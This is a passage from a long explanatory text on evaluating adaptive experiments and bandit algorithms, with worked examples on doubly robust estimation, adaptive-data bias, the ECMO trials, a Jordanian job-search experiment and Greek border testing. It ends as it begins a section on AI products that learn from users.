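$$\hat\Gamma_t(a) = \hat m_t(a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = a\}}{e_t(a)}\,\big(R_t - \hat m_t(a)\big),$$

where $\hat m_t(a)$ is the prediction and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{A_t = a\}$ is 1 if the person received option $a$ and 0 otherwise. The average of these contributions estimates the option's value.

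Suppose the lender predicts an average gain of 0.1 per loan, so the predictions for 100 applicants add up to 10. The ten accepted applicants gained 1 in total, as predicted, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 10. The two methods differ if the lender happens to accept 15 applicants and nine repay. The repayment rate is still 60%, but simple weighting now gives 15, while the doubly robust estimate stays at 10.

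Here the prediction hardly reduces the standard deviation, because most of the noise comes from which applicants repay. The standard deviation would fall from about 16 to 11 if a model could divide the applicants into two halves with repayment rates of 95% and 25%.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is reliable if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. When the system has recorded its propensities, the estimate is right on average even with a bad model, provided the model uses only earlier data. A model that wrongly predicted that everyone would repay would only raise the estimate's standard deviation, to about 20.

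The prediction model should learn from failures as well as successes. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, trained small language models on 5,000 simulated log entries to answer multiple-choice questions about banking queries. When the models answered only if they were at least 95% confident, one trained on successes alone answered 91.6% of questions and got 94.2% of those right, while one trained on both successes and failures answered 74.3% and got 98.6% of those right.

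### Why recorded averages are too low

When there are only a few options, it seems natural to skip the weighting and compare their average results. But if the system used early results to decide which options to keep trying, those averages are biased downwards. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example with two options and three people. The system tries each option once and gives the third person the one that did better, choosing option 1 in a tie. Suppose both options succeed half the time. There are three possibilities for option 1:

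- It succeeds on its first try (probability 0.5). The system uses it again, and its average is then 0.75 in expectation.
- Both options fail (probability 0.25). The system uses option 1 again, and its expected average is 0.25.
- Option 1 fails and option 2 succeeds (probability 0.25). The system drops option 1, whose average stays at 0.

The expected average is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375, which is below the true success rate of 0.5. This happens because an option that starts luckily is tried more often, which pulls its average back towards the true rate, while the average of an option that starts unluckily has no chance to recover.

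Option 2 has the same bias, but the expected average over all three people is 0.5 because the luckier option is tried more often. Adaptive choice therefore biases the averages for individual options but not effective utility. Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never upwards for greedy learning, ε-greedy and a common type of UCB, and they extend the result to Thompson sampling.

The bias matters most for regret when the system has stopped choosing the best option. If the greedy learner from earlier drops treatment B after one failure, an analyst comparing recorded averages would estimate zero regret, while the actual regret grows by 0.1 with each patient.

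### What adaptive weighting corrects

Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias, but it makes the error much larger in some runs than in others. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an experiment on two identical options. The first half splits people equally between the options, and the second half assigns 90% of its people to whichever option looked better. For a given option, each second-half result has a weight of about 1.1 if the option looked better and 10 if it looked worse. The second half therefore adds three times as much noise to an option's estimate in runs where that option looked worse. Over many runs, the estimates form a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, so a confidence interval based on a single bell curve is unreliable.

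Their remedy is to take a weighted average of the doubly robust contributions:

$$\hat Q(a) = \frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat\Gamma_t(a)}{\sum_t h_t}, \qquad \text{for example } h_t = \sqrt{e_t(a)/T}.$$

A contribution's variance is roughly proportional to $1/e_t(a)$. Multiplying the contribution by $h_t$ multiplies its variance by $h_t^2$, which cancels the propensity, so each person adds about the same variance. This makes ordinary confidence intervals approximately valid in large samples, but it also introduces a small bias that disappears as the experiment grows. Hadad and colleagues also propose a version that gives even less weight to results with very small propensities.

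In simulations of up to 100,000 people, confidence intervals around the adaptively weighted estimates contained the true value about as often as they should. Intervals around plain averages contained it far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. But the plain averages themselves were often closer to the true value, especially when the options clearly differed, so the most accurate estimate may not have a reliable interval.

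Adaptive weighting requires known propensities that don't shrink too fast, and no weighting can make up for the system having tried an option only a few times. For UCB and other methods without random choices, Hadad and colleagues suggest confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks the results. These are usually wider, and they require a known range for outcomes or a limit on their variance.

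### Whether the system would do as well again

A deployer may also want to know what effective utility to expect if it ran the same algorithm again on similar people. The earlier design tries A and B on 50 people each and gives the winner to the rest of 10,000. Its effective utility is about 0.60 if the trial picks B and 0.50 if it picks A, and averages 0.584 over many runs. An ordinary 95% confidence interval treats the 10,000 outcomes as independent and extends about one percentage point either side of the observed average. That interval would contain 0.584 in only about 10% of runs.

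*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to build a confidence interval for an algorithm's average reward. The method estimates each option's outcomes from the log, runs the algorithm many times on simulated people, and widens the interval to allow for errors in the estimates. In tests with 500 rounds, its 90% intervals had reliable coverage, while those from standard methods often fell short of 90%. The same simulator can estimate how a simpler policy would have done. For data from an adaptive algorithm, the coverage guarantee requires every option to keep some chance of being chosen, so it would not apply to a trial that permanently commits to one treatment.

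### Mistaking change over time for a difference between options

So far, each option's success rate has stayed constant. Suppose instead that everyone does better in the second week of a programme, just as the system happens to move people from option A to option B.

| | People on A | Success on A | People on B | Success on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 800 | 45% | 200 | 40% |
| Week 2 | 200 | 65% | 800 | 60% |
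| Both weeks | 1,000 | 49% | 1,000 | 56% |

A is five points better in each week, but B looks seven points better overall because most of its results come from the good week. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Weighting each result by the inverse of its recorded probability (0.8 or 0.2) gives the correct averages of 55% for A and 50% for B.

A trial with a constant split avoids the problem because each option's share of people is the same every day. Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, ask whether an adaptive experiment can be similarly robust. They simulate a week with 100 users a day, in which results depend on the day. The aim is to find the option with the best average over the week.

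Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the day, often failed to collect enough data to find a good option. A version of UCB that took the day into account also failed, because it often used a single option for an entire day and so learned nothing about how the others performed that day. Better analysis afterwards could not have solved this, because Qin and Russo already used a correct statistical model to make every final choice.

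The paper's own method, deconfounded Thompson sampling, assigns each option with a probability equal to its chance of having the best average over the week, given a model that includes day effects. On Monday the system can't know how the options will do on Sunday, so it usually keeps several of them in use. By the end of the simulated week, it found a nearly optimal option about as reliably as an equal split did, with much less regret during the week. However, the deployer has to know which kinds of change to allow for and build them into the model.

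Fiez, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Three Worlds*, report on live marketing tests at Amazon. They gave half of the traffic to Thompson sampling and half to a method that splits traffic equally and drops options once they are clearly worse. In one test, the second method dropped an option after two weeks, but Thompson sampling ended up giving that same option nearly all its traffic. The other options had improved after about day 30, when Thompson sampling was hardly using them, so its averages for them stayed too low. Fiez and colleagues picked this test and several others from dozens, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The company might never have noticed this failure without the half of the traffic given to the second method.

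### Proxies, late outcomes and people who leave

Correct weights only help if the log contains the outcome that matters. Systems often learn from a signal that arrives quickly, such as whether a customer reopens a support ticket, an example that Yuan uses. If each signal is wrong with probability $f$, a system that is right with probability $p$ has a recorded success rate of

$$f + (1-2f)\,p.$$

If $f$ = 10%, a system that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 82% of the time. An analyst who knows $f$ can calculate the true rate from the apparent one.

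If the errors differ between options, the proxy can rank them wrongly. Suppose one kind of reply solves 80% of problems, and all the remaining customers reopen their tickets. A second kind solves 70%, but half of the remaining customers give up without reopening theirs. The logged success rates are 80% and 85%, so a system that learned from them would choose the worse reply.

Late outcomes can cause a similar mistake. Suppose 10% of borrowers default within six months and 20% within a year, whichever of two equally good models approved them. If a lender switched models six months ago, the recorded default rate is at most 10% for the new model's loans but 20% for loans made a year ago. Comparing loans at the same age removes the difference. Delay harms the final choice less than it harms the people treated in the meantime. Qin and Russo's guarantee for the final choice doesn't get worse with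 delay if the experimenter waits for all the results, but their guarantee during the experiment depends only on results that have arrived.

Some outcomes are never recorded. Suppose a health app tries two versions on 1,000 users each. With version A, 100 users delete the app and 450 of the other 900 reach their walking goal, a rate of 50%. With version B, 400 delete it and 360 of the other 600 reach the goal, a rate of 60%. B looks better only because the calculation leaves out more of its users. Among everyone who started, the true rate is between 45% and 55% for A and between 36% and 76% for B, depending on what happened to those who left. These ranges overlap, so it is impossible to tell from the log alone which version was better.

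### Recent methods for one-sided feedback

The same kind of reasoning applies to selective labels, where outcomes are missing for refused cases. Mansouri limits how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded features. Suppose 80% of accepted borrowers repay, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds for similar refused applicants differ by at most a factor of 2, between 67% and 89% of them would repay. A lender that breaks even at 70% can't tell from this range whether refusing them was a mistake, but it could if the factor were below about 1.7. The data don't determine the factor, so the analyst has to justify it from other knowledge.

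Mansouri applied this approach to the worst 5% of prediction errors in the LendingClub data. Of three models, the one that gave extra weight to defaults looked best on accepted borrowers but worst once the estimates included all applicants. That result relies on extrapolating to people below the minimum score. To check the method, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid about 55% of the outcomes, and compared pairs of models. Assuming that hidden cases resembled observed ones gave a verdict on all 120 comparisons, but 16 of the verdicts were wrong. With the correct limit on the odds and the worst 5% of errors, the method got 37 of 60 comparisons right and left 23 undecided.

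Collecting some of the missing outcomes narrows the range. In the same data, recovering the 16% of hidden outcomes that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity about one model's errors, compared with 16% for a random selection of the same size. This works when the outcomes exist, as when a hospital's former patients have records elsewhere, but not for refused loans.

Another difficulty is that loan officers may have acted on impressions they didn't record. In *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback*, Chu, Yang and colleagues (2025) handle this problem with a shadow variable, a recorded feature that is related to the outcome but is independent of the decision given the outcome and the other features.

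For example, suppose age is such a feature. The bank accepts 44 of every 100 older applicants, of whom 40 repay, and 32 of every 100 younger ones, of whom 20 repay. Let $p$ be the chance of acceptance for someone who would repay and $q$ the chance for someone who would default, both the same at any age. Then

$$\frac{40}{p} + \frac{4}{q} = 100, \qquad \frac{20}{p} + \frac{12}{q} = 100,$$

which gives $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.2$. So 80% of all older applicants and 40% of younger ones would repay, compared with 91% and 63% of those accepted. Chu and colleagues develop efficient estimators for more general cases. But if officers did take age into account directly, the answer would be wrong, and the method can't help with applicants who had no chance of acceptance.

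### What to record and report

A deployer that wants others to be able to check its effective utility and regret should do the following:

- Record the probability of every available decision at the time of choice, along with the facts that the system used and the version of the policy.
- Keep everyone who entered the programme in the log, with the dates of decisions and outcomes, and report how many outcomes are late or missing. If the system learns from a proxy, measure the real outcome for a sample of people.
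- Report results by period, so that losses in the first weeks don't disappear into the overall average.
- Report results by group for everyone who applied. Acceptance rates are easy to compare, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that measures which depend on outcomes can mislead if they cover only accepted people.
- Run a comparison policy on some people over the same period, such as the previous policy or an equal split.
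- Assign a small share of people at random throughout, where the possible harm is acceptable. In a programme of 50,000 people, a 2% share would put 500 on each of two treatments. If their success rates were 50% and 60%, this would cost about 50 successes compared with giving everyone the better one. The estimated difference would have a standard error of about three percentage points, enough to detect a gap of ten points but not one of two.
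- Give an interval for every estimate, and state whether it describes the people already treated, a repeat of the same algorithm, or a policy that nobody has used.

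## Clinical trials and public programmes that adapt to results

In 1933 William Thompson proposed, with patients in mind, that a trial should shift towards the treatment that seems to be working. Statisticians now call this response-adaptive randomisation. The trial still assigns treatments at random, but the probabilities depend on earlier patients' results. Doctors hardly used the idea for fifty years. One of the first trials to use it compared two treatments for newborns who were close to death. People still cite that trial as a key reason not to use the method, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

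### The ECMO trial

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a modified heart-lung machine to draw blood out of the body, add oxygen and pump the blood back, which gives damaged lungs time to heal. By the early 1980s, doctors had tried it on 40 larger newborns whom they expected to die, and 28 survived. There was no control group, so nobody knew how many would have survived with the conventional treatment, a ventilator and drugs.

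Doctors at the University of Michigan wanted a randomised trial but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from every second infant. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their solution, a rule known as randomised play-the-winner. It works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Start with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
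2. For each new infant, draw a ball at random, give that treatment and put the ball back.
3. If the infant survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, add a ball for the other one.
4. After adding ten balls of one kind, stop randomising and give everyone that treatment.

Twelve infants entered the trial between October 1982 and April 1984. The entry criteria were meant to select infants with at least an 80% risk of death. The first infant got ECMO and survived, which made the odds two to one that the next would be assigned to ECMO. The second, the only one to get conventional treatment, died, which raised the odds to three to one. The next eight infants all got ECMO and survived, and so did two more after randomisation had stopped. One of the 11 infants who survived on ECMO had a brain haemorrhage that caused severe neurological damage.

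Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO improves survival. Many readers disagreed, and Ware (1989) reports in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* that commentators objected to a control group of one infant, who was also the most severely ill in the study. The Michigan doctors said that at most 20% of such infants had survived in the past, but they published no data on those patients. Another hospital had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

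The numbers alone were also weak evidence. Suppose ECMO made no difference and one of the ten randomised infants was going to die on either treatment. If each infant was equally likely to get the single conventional place, that infant had a one in ten chance of getting it.

The rule was likely to produce such a small control group. Suppose ECMO always works and conventional treatment always fails. Then each infant's result adds an ECMO ball, and infant number $i$ gets conventional treatment with probability $1/(i+1)$. On average, about two of the first ten infants get it, and there is a 36% chance that at most one does. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the chance of at most one infant in ten getting conventional treatment would have been 13%.

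The planners had designed the trial to choose the better treatment, not to measure how much better it was. They calculated that if survival rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, ten infants would give a 95% chance of choosing correctly. The design suited that purpose, and the trial probably did pick the better treatment. But other hospitals had to decide whether to use an invasive procedure with a risk of brain haemorrhage, and the trial gave them almost no information about the alternative.

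### The second trial

Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard hospitals in Boston decided they needed another trial. They assigned infants to the two treatments in equal numbers until four had died on one, then gave every later infant the other. Of the first 19 infants, ten got conventional treatment and four of those died, while all nine on ECMO survived. The hospitals then gave ECMO to 20 more infants, and 19 survived.

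Before the trial, Ware's group had looked up 13 similar infants whom the two hospitals had treated conventionally in 1982 and 1983. Only two (15%) had survived, compared with six of the ten infants treated conventionally in the trial. Some of this difference could be chance because the numbers are small, but it shows how unreliable a comparison with old records can be. The Michigan trial had relied heavily on such a comparison.

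Even the second trial gave fairly imprecise results. Among the 19 randomised infants alone, all four deaths would fall in the conventional group by chance about 5.4% of the time. With the second phase included, Ware found a significant difference and a one-sided 95% confidence limit of 13 percentage points for the improvement in survival. He acknowledged that the second phase had no simultaneous control group, so its infants might have differed from the earlier ones.

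*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports that a later review pooled four trials in newborns and found 77% survival with ECMO and 44% with conventional treatment. ECMO became standard practice for newborns with respiratory failure between 1980 and 2000, according to *The Story of ECMO*. So the Michigan doctors were right about which treatment was better, although the pooled gap of 33 percentage points is much smaller than their own results suggested.

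### Benefit to participants against statistical power

Robertson and colleagues say that the controversy led to very little use of response-adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years. One exception was a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same urn rule but started with a run-in period to prevent a large imbalance. Statisticians kept developing new methods but argued about whether anyone should use them, and one critic advised trial planners to "Just Say No" to the approach.

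Much of the argument concerns power, the probability that a trial detects a real difference. The table shows simulations by Robertson and colleagues in which one treatment succeeds for 25% of patients and the other for 35%. A trial that splits patients equally between the treatments needs 654 patients to detect this difference with 80% power, so the simulated 200-patient trials are underpowered whatever design they use.

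| Assignment | On better treatment, 200 patients | Successes | On better treatment, 654 patients | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | 60 | 50% | 196 |
| Ratio chosen to preserve power | 54% | 61 | 54% | 199 |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 63% | 63 | 71% | 210 |
| Thompson sampling | 74% | 65 | 85% | 220 |
| Forward-looking bandit rule | 79% | 66 | 89% | 222 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 70 | 100% | 229 |

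The damped version starts with an equal split and gradually gives the results more influence. By the end, it assigns 75% of new patients to a treatment with a 90% chance of being better, compared with 90% under ordinary Thompson sampling. The forward-looking rule takes into account how much each result could help patients who have yet to enter the trial.

Critics point out that a trial can also shift patients toward the worse treatment. In 14% of the simulated 200-patient trials, Thompson sampling assigned at least 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. In the larger trials, it assigned at least 65 more patients to the worse treatment only 4% of the time. Robertson and colleagues reply that the risk is highest when the treatments are nearly equal, and that a wrong assignment then does the least harm.

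A design that works well for participants loses power because it leaves very few of them in one group, and the size of the smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. In *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases*, Williamson, Jacko and colleagues (2016) simulated trials of 75 patients to compare an equal split with the bandit design that maximises expected successes in the trial. When one treatment had a success rate of 50%, the bandit design's power stayed below 30% for every success rate they tried for the other treatment, from 10% to 90%.

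A compromise between the pure bandit design and an equal split has two safeguards. Each patient has at least a 10% chance of getting either treatment, and the design imposes a heavy penalty if either treatment ends up with fewer than 15% of the patients. In tests, this design put up to 85% of patients on the better treatment, compared with about 95% for the pure bandit design, while its statistical power stayed much closer to that of an equal split.

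A rough calculation shows why a few extra patients on the worse treatment help so much. Suppose a trial has 75 patients and its two treatments succeed for 50% and 90% of those who receive them. The expected difference is 4.2 standard errors if the patients are split equally, 2.6 if 64 get the better treatment and 11 the worse one, and 1.6 if the split is 71 and 4. A conventional test requires a difference of about two standard errors, so having 11 patients on the worse treatment instead of 4 makes the trial likely to detect the difference.

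Those seven patients tend to come late in the trial. Williamson and colleagues found that their design often did not meet the minimum until the last 15 patients or so. By then the evidence against the worse treatment is at its strongest, so the assignment is hard to defend to the patient who gets it. An equal split at the start would produce the same number of observations while doctors were still uncertain which treatment was better.

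It is also possible to adapt without losing power. For a fixed level of power, the expected number of failures is lowest when the share of patients on the better treatment is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_1}}{\sqrt{p_0}+\sqrt{p_1}},$$

where $p_1$ is the success rate of the better treatment and $p_0$ that of the other. The trial estimates both rates as it goes along. With rates of 35% and 25%, the share is 54%. This is the second row of the table, and it produces only one extra success among 200 patients. So supporters are right that adaptation doesn't always reduce power, but in this example the version that preserves power does hardly anything for participants.

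An equal split doesn't always maximise power. If the treatments succeed for 70% and 90% of patients, the most powerful design puts about 60% of patients on the worse treatment, because its results vary more. Here, departing from an equal split for purely scientific reasons harms participants.

The conflict can be milder with several treatments, as it was in Kasy and Sautmann's simulations. Robertson and colleagues cite a bandit design that, in some scenarios with several treatments, produced more successes than an equal split and was more likely to confirm the best treatment. In other simulations with several treatments, common adaptive methods did worse, but these were all variants of damped Thompson sampling, so the results may not apply to other methods.

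Better analysis can recover some of the lost power. In *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials*, Barnett, Villar and colleagues (2021) test for a difference using the assignment probabilities instead of the patients' outcomes. Patients enter in blocks, and the test counts the blocks in which the new treatment had more than an even chance of being assigned. One of their examples has ten blocks of two patients. If the treatments are equally good, the new one is favoured in all ten blocks only 4.3% of the time, so that result is evidence that it is better. In their simulations, the test had nearly as much power as an ordinary test after an equal split. But it only indicates whether one treatment is better. A doctor weighing a treatment against its side effects also needs to know how much better it is, and that estimate still depends on the few patients who got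 the other treatment.

Trials can also produce false positives when success rates change over time. Robertson and colleagues report simulations of a 100-patient trial in which two treatments were equally good throughout, but the success rate on both rose during the trial. With the largest rise, 24 percentage points, the forward-looking bandit rule produced a false positive almost 25% of the time, compared with 5% when there was no trend. The trend hardly affected the design that preserves power. Other analyses can correct for such trends, usually with some loss of power.

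Some ethicists also object that once a trial favours one treatment, it is wrong to give anyone the other. Doctors usually justify randomisation by equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, and these ethicists think the results have then removed that uncertainty. Robertson and colleagues answer that equipoise can also mean disagreement among experts, who need not be evenly divided. This seems right, and in any case an equal split has the same difficulty, because it continues to assign half the patients to one treatment even when the results so far favour the other.

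### Rare diseases

The case for favouring participants is strongest when few patients will be treated after the trial. Statisticians use the term "patient horizon" for everyone a trial's conclusion could help, including its participants. A trial for a rare childhood cancer may include a large share of these people, while a trial for coronary artery disease includes almost none of them.

In the table, Thompson sampling gained five successes among 200 patients. Suppose it also raised the chance of adopting the worse treatment after the trial by five percentage points. With a gap of 10 points between the treatments, Thompson sampling would be better overall only if fewer than 1,000 patients were treated after the trial.

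Adaptive designs use earlier results to choose the next patient's treatment, so they are also more practical in rare diseases, where patients arrive slowly and doctors may know how one patient did before the next enters. But Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, point out that statistical rigour is hardest to maintain when few patients can be recruited. A trial in a rare disease may lack the power to detect a moderate difference even with an equal split. Adapting then loses less statistical power, because the trial was already unlikely to give a clear answer.

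Smith and Villar also wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet used the optimal solution to the bandit problem in a real clinical trial. One reason is that this solution doesn't randomise. A doctor who can predict the next treatment might enrol a healthier or a sicker patient accordingly, which would bias the comparison.

### Modern adaptive trials and regulators

Recent trials have mostly used response-adaptive randomisation as one part of a larger design. I-SPY 2 and BATTLE, both cancer trials, assigned drugs according to how well they had worked in patients with similar biological markers. REMAP-CAP (Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for Community-acquired Pneumonia) is a platform trial, which runs continuously and lets researchers add treatments as they become available. Its organisers later adapted it to study COVID-19.

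Robertson and colleagues say that the main aim of these trials was to find the best treatment for particular kinds of patient, so benefit to participants was secondary. The most important feature of I-SPY 2 was arguably its rule for dropping treatments, promoting successful ones and adding new ones. Not every benefit of such a trial therefore comes from its changing assignment probabilities. If a trial drops a harmful drug after 100 patients, later patients benefit even if the trial had split patients equally among treatments until then.

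Platform trials may also run for years, during which standard care and the mix of patients can change. This makes them more vulnerable to the false positives described above. Rules that always assign a substantial share of patients to the control treatment are much less affected.

Regulators are especially concerned about false positives because they have to decide whether a drug can be sold. Caria, Gordon and colleagues note in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally recommended simple designs, with an exception for stopping a trial early. The agency has since published guidance on adaptive trials, and the 2019 version discusses using simulations at the planning stage. The sponsor simulates many trials in which the treatments are equally good, counts how often the planned analysis declares a difference, and makes the test stricter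 if this happens too often. This approach offers no guarantee for situations outside the simulations, such as an unexpected trend.

There are also practical obstacles. Robertson and colleagues report that most British trial units pay outside companies to run their randomisation, and that common providers charge for each change in the allocation ratio as a change to the trial. Randomisation also has to stop while the company makes the change. Someone independent usually has to handle the interim results, because doctors who saw the current allocation probabilities could work out which treatment was ahead.

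### Help with finding work in Jordan

Caria and colleagues tested an adaptive method in a social programme. Between February and December 2019, the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, enrolled 3,770 jobseekers in three Jordanian cities. Of these, 1,663 were Syrian refugees and 2,107 were Jordanians. Only 2% had a wage job when they joined, and many lived below the national poverty line.

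An earlier version of the study, by Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, describes the help in detail. Everyone received 4 Jordanian dinars and a short flyer about job interviews. The control group got nothing more, and the others got one of three kinds of help:

- Cash: 65 dinars (about $92), which would cover a typical refugee's job-search costs for about ten weeks. Staff suggested using it for the search, but people could spend it as they liked.
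- Information: advice on interviews and on workers' legal rights, with videos and a scratch card that corrected common myths.
- A nudge: a four-week calendar for planning the job search, with text-message reminders for people who sent in their goals.

The researchers divided participants into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience. They used a method they call the Tempered Thompson Algorithm, which gives each option a probability of

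$$(1-\gamma)\,\hat p_{d} + \frac{\gamma}{k},$$

where $\hat p_d$ is the current probability that option $d$ is the best one for the person's group, $k$ is the number of options and $\gamma$ is the share of people assigned purely at random. With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary Thompson sampling, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is an equal split. The experiment used $\gamma = 0.2$ and four options, so each always had a probability of at least 5%. If cash had a 70% chance of being best for some group, people in that group would get it with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.61.

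In the long run, this setting reduces regret per participant to 20% of what an equal split would cause. It can also roughly double the standard error for the options that the algorithm rarely uses. The method combines each group's results with those of the other groups, so that it doesn't rely on very few people in the smaller groups. It gives the other groups' results less weight the more the groups turn out to differ.

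The algorithm learned from a short phone survey that asked people, six weeks after they joined, whether they had a wage job. In the control group, 4.9% did. The rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with cash, 0.3 points higher with the nudge and 0.5 points lower with information, but all of these differences could easily be due to chance. The algorithm favoured the nudge for a while, but with so little to learn from, it kept the overall shares fairly close to 25% each. It moved further from equal shares for some groups, and by the last week it was giving cash to almost 60% of new Syrian women with little education and no work experience.

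Caria and colleagues say that targeting raised employment by one percentage point, or 20%. This figure compares two policies that could follow the experiment. Giving each group its best option would raise six-week employment by an estimated 1.7 points over no help, while giving everyone the best single option would raise it by about half a point. The uncertainty intervals for these estimates overlap. During the experiment, participants' estimated gain over an equal split was close to zero.

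Longer surveys after two and four months gave very different results for the refugees. Cash raised employment among Syrians by 5.2 percentage points after two months and by 3.8 points after four, when it also raised their earnings by 65%. The other two kinds of help affected employment and earnings after two months, but the effects were weaker and no longer clear after four. None of the three had a clear effect on the Jordanians' employment.

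The six-week survey may have missed jobs that people already had. A stranger conducted it, whereas the staff member who had enrolled each person made the later calls. Caria and colleagues think refugees were more willing to tell someone they knew about informal work. They support this with their finding that much of the increase at two months was in jobs paying just below the legal minimum for formal work. If they are right, the main problem was that the algorithm learned from a poor measurement, and waiting longer with the same survey might not have helped.

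The algorithm did not use the results of the later surveys, but Caria and colleagues simulated how it would have performed with the two-month results. Simulated employment was 11.2% with no help, 12.4% with an equal split and 13.4% with the adaptive method, so adapting nearly doubled the programme's benefit. For 3,770 participants, the extra percentage point would mean about 38 more people in work. The simulation assumed that the estimated effects were the true ones, so this gain is plausible but was not measured.

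Using two-month results would have caused little delay. Enrolment lasted about 42 weeks, and the first two-month results came in after about nine. Four-month results would have started to arrive only after 17 weeks, roughly 40% of the way through enrolment. An algorithm that waited for them would have split everyone enrolled before then equally among the options. A compromise would be to start with early results and update the estimates as later ones come in, but this helps only if the early results roughly indicate which options do better later.

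In an article for VoxDev, a website about development economics, the researchers say the experiment shows how important it is to choose the right outcome. Local staff's predictions also illustrate this. Before the results were known, staff predicted that 20% of people who got cash would be employed after six weeks, which was far too optimistic. But they expected cash to work best, as it later did for the refugees, while the algorithm favoured the nudge for part of the experiment.

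Employment is also an imperfect measure of how participants fared. Among Jordanians who received cash, employment fell by 2.9 points after four months, though this could be due to chance, and an index of well-being rose by a small but significant amount. Caria and colleagues suggest that the money may have allowed some of them to turn down jobs they didn't want. An algorithm that maximised employment would record those refusals as failures.

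### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece didn't have enough coronavirus tests for every arriving traveller, so it used a system called Eva to choose whom to test. Eva used travellers' details and recent test results to estimate which kinds of traveller were most likely to be infected. It also allocated some tests to kinds of traveller for which it had little data, to improve its estimates.

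A border authority can use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how many infections a different policy would have found. Suppose 10,000 people arrive and there are 2,000 tests. The system tests 1,500 of the 2,000 people in a high-risk group and finds 30 infections, and tests 500 of the other 8,000 and finds two. If it chose people at random within each group, dividing the infections found by the share tested gives estimated totals of 30/0.75 = 40 in the first group and 2/0.0625 = 32 in the second. Testing 2,000 arrivals at random would find, on average, a fifth of these 72 infections, or about 14, compared with the 32 that the system found.

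One more positive result in the second group would add 16 to the estimated number of infections, which is another reason to keep testing some people who look low-risk.

Eva differs from the other cases in who benefits. A patient in a trial gains directly from a better treatment, whereas a traveller who tests positive may gain little and have to isolate. Most of the benefit goes to people whom the traveller would otherwise have infected. The number of infections found is therefore a reasonable measure of the programme's success but a poor measure of the travellers' own welfare.

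### How much participants gained

The table compares the estimated gains from adapting over an equal split. The estimates for the two ECMO trials are based on pooled survival rates of 77% and 44%, applied to the number of infants who got each treatment. The farmers are those in Kasy and Sautmann's phone experiment in India.

| Case | Outcome | Gain per 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| ECMO, Michigan | Survival | 14 |
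| ECMO, Harvard | Survival | 8 |
| Simulated trial, Thompson sampling, 654 patients | Treatment success | 3.7 |
| Calls to farmers | Completed call | 0.9 |
| Jordan, as carried out | Employment after six weeks | About 0 |
| Jordan, simulated with later results | Employment after two months | 1.0 |

The ECMO trials had by far the largest gains because the treatments differed so much and the doctors usually knew the outcome within days. But the trials involved very few people. In Michigan, the gain was between one and two more survivors than an equal split of the twelve infants would have produced. In Jordan, even a perfect algorithm could have achieved little with the six-week survey, because the survey showed hardly any difference between the options.

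These figures leave out people who enter later trials because an earlier one was inconclusive. At the pooled survival rates, about three more of the ten Harvard infants on conventional treatment would have been expected to survive on ECMO, which is more than the Michigan design gained for its own participants. An equal split in Michigan might not have prevented the second trial, because the result from six infants on each treatment could easily have been unclear too. But if that result had persuaded the Harvard doctors, the equal split would probably have saved more infants at Harvard than it lost in Michigan.

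## AI products that learn from their users

A language-model product can learn from live use in much the same way as an adaptive trial. Users react to the current version of the model, for example by accepting a suggestion or clicking a thumbs-up, and the company converts these reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded responses more likely, releases the updated version, and repeats the cycle. Each version is a policy, and measured effective utility is the average reward across all the versions that people used.

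### Where live learning happens

Most language models do most of their learning before release. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, most providers train on fixed data sets or on ratings from paid workers, and release a new model every few months. Some companies store users' reactions and use them to train a later release, as OpenAI and Meta did in the cases below.

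Learning continuously from live use suits products that get fast, plentiful feedback, such as recommendation feeds and code editors. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained on viewers' reactions. In live tests, this training raised time spent in the app by 0.3% and watch time by 0.6%, both measures of attention.

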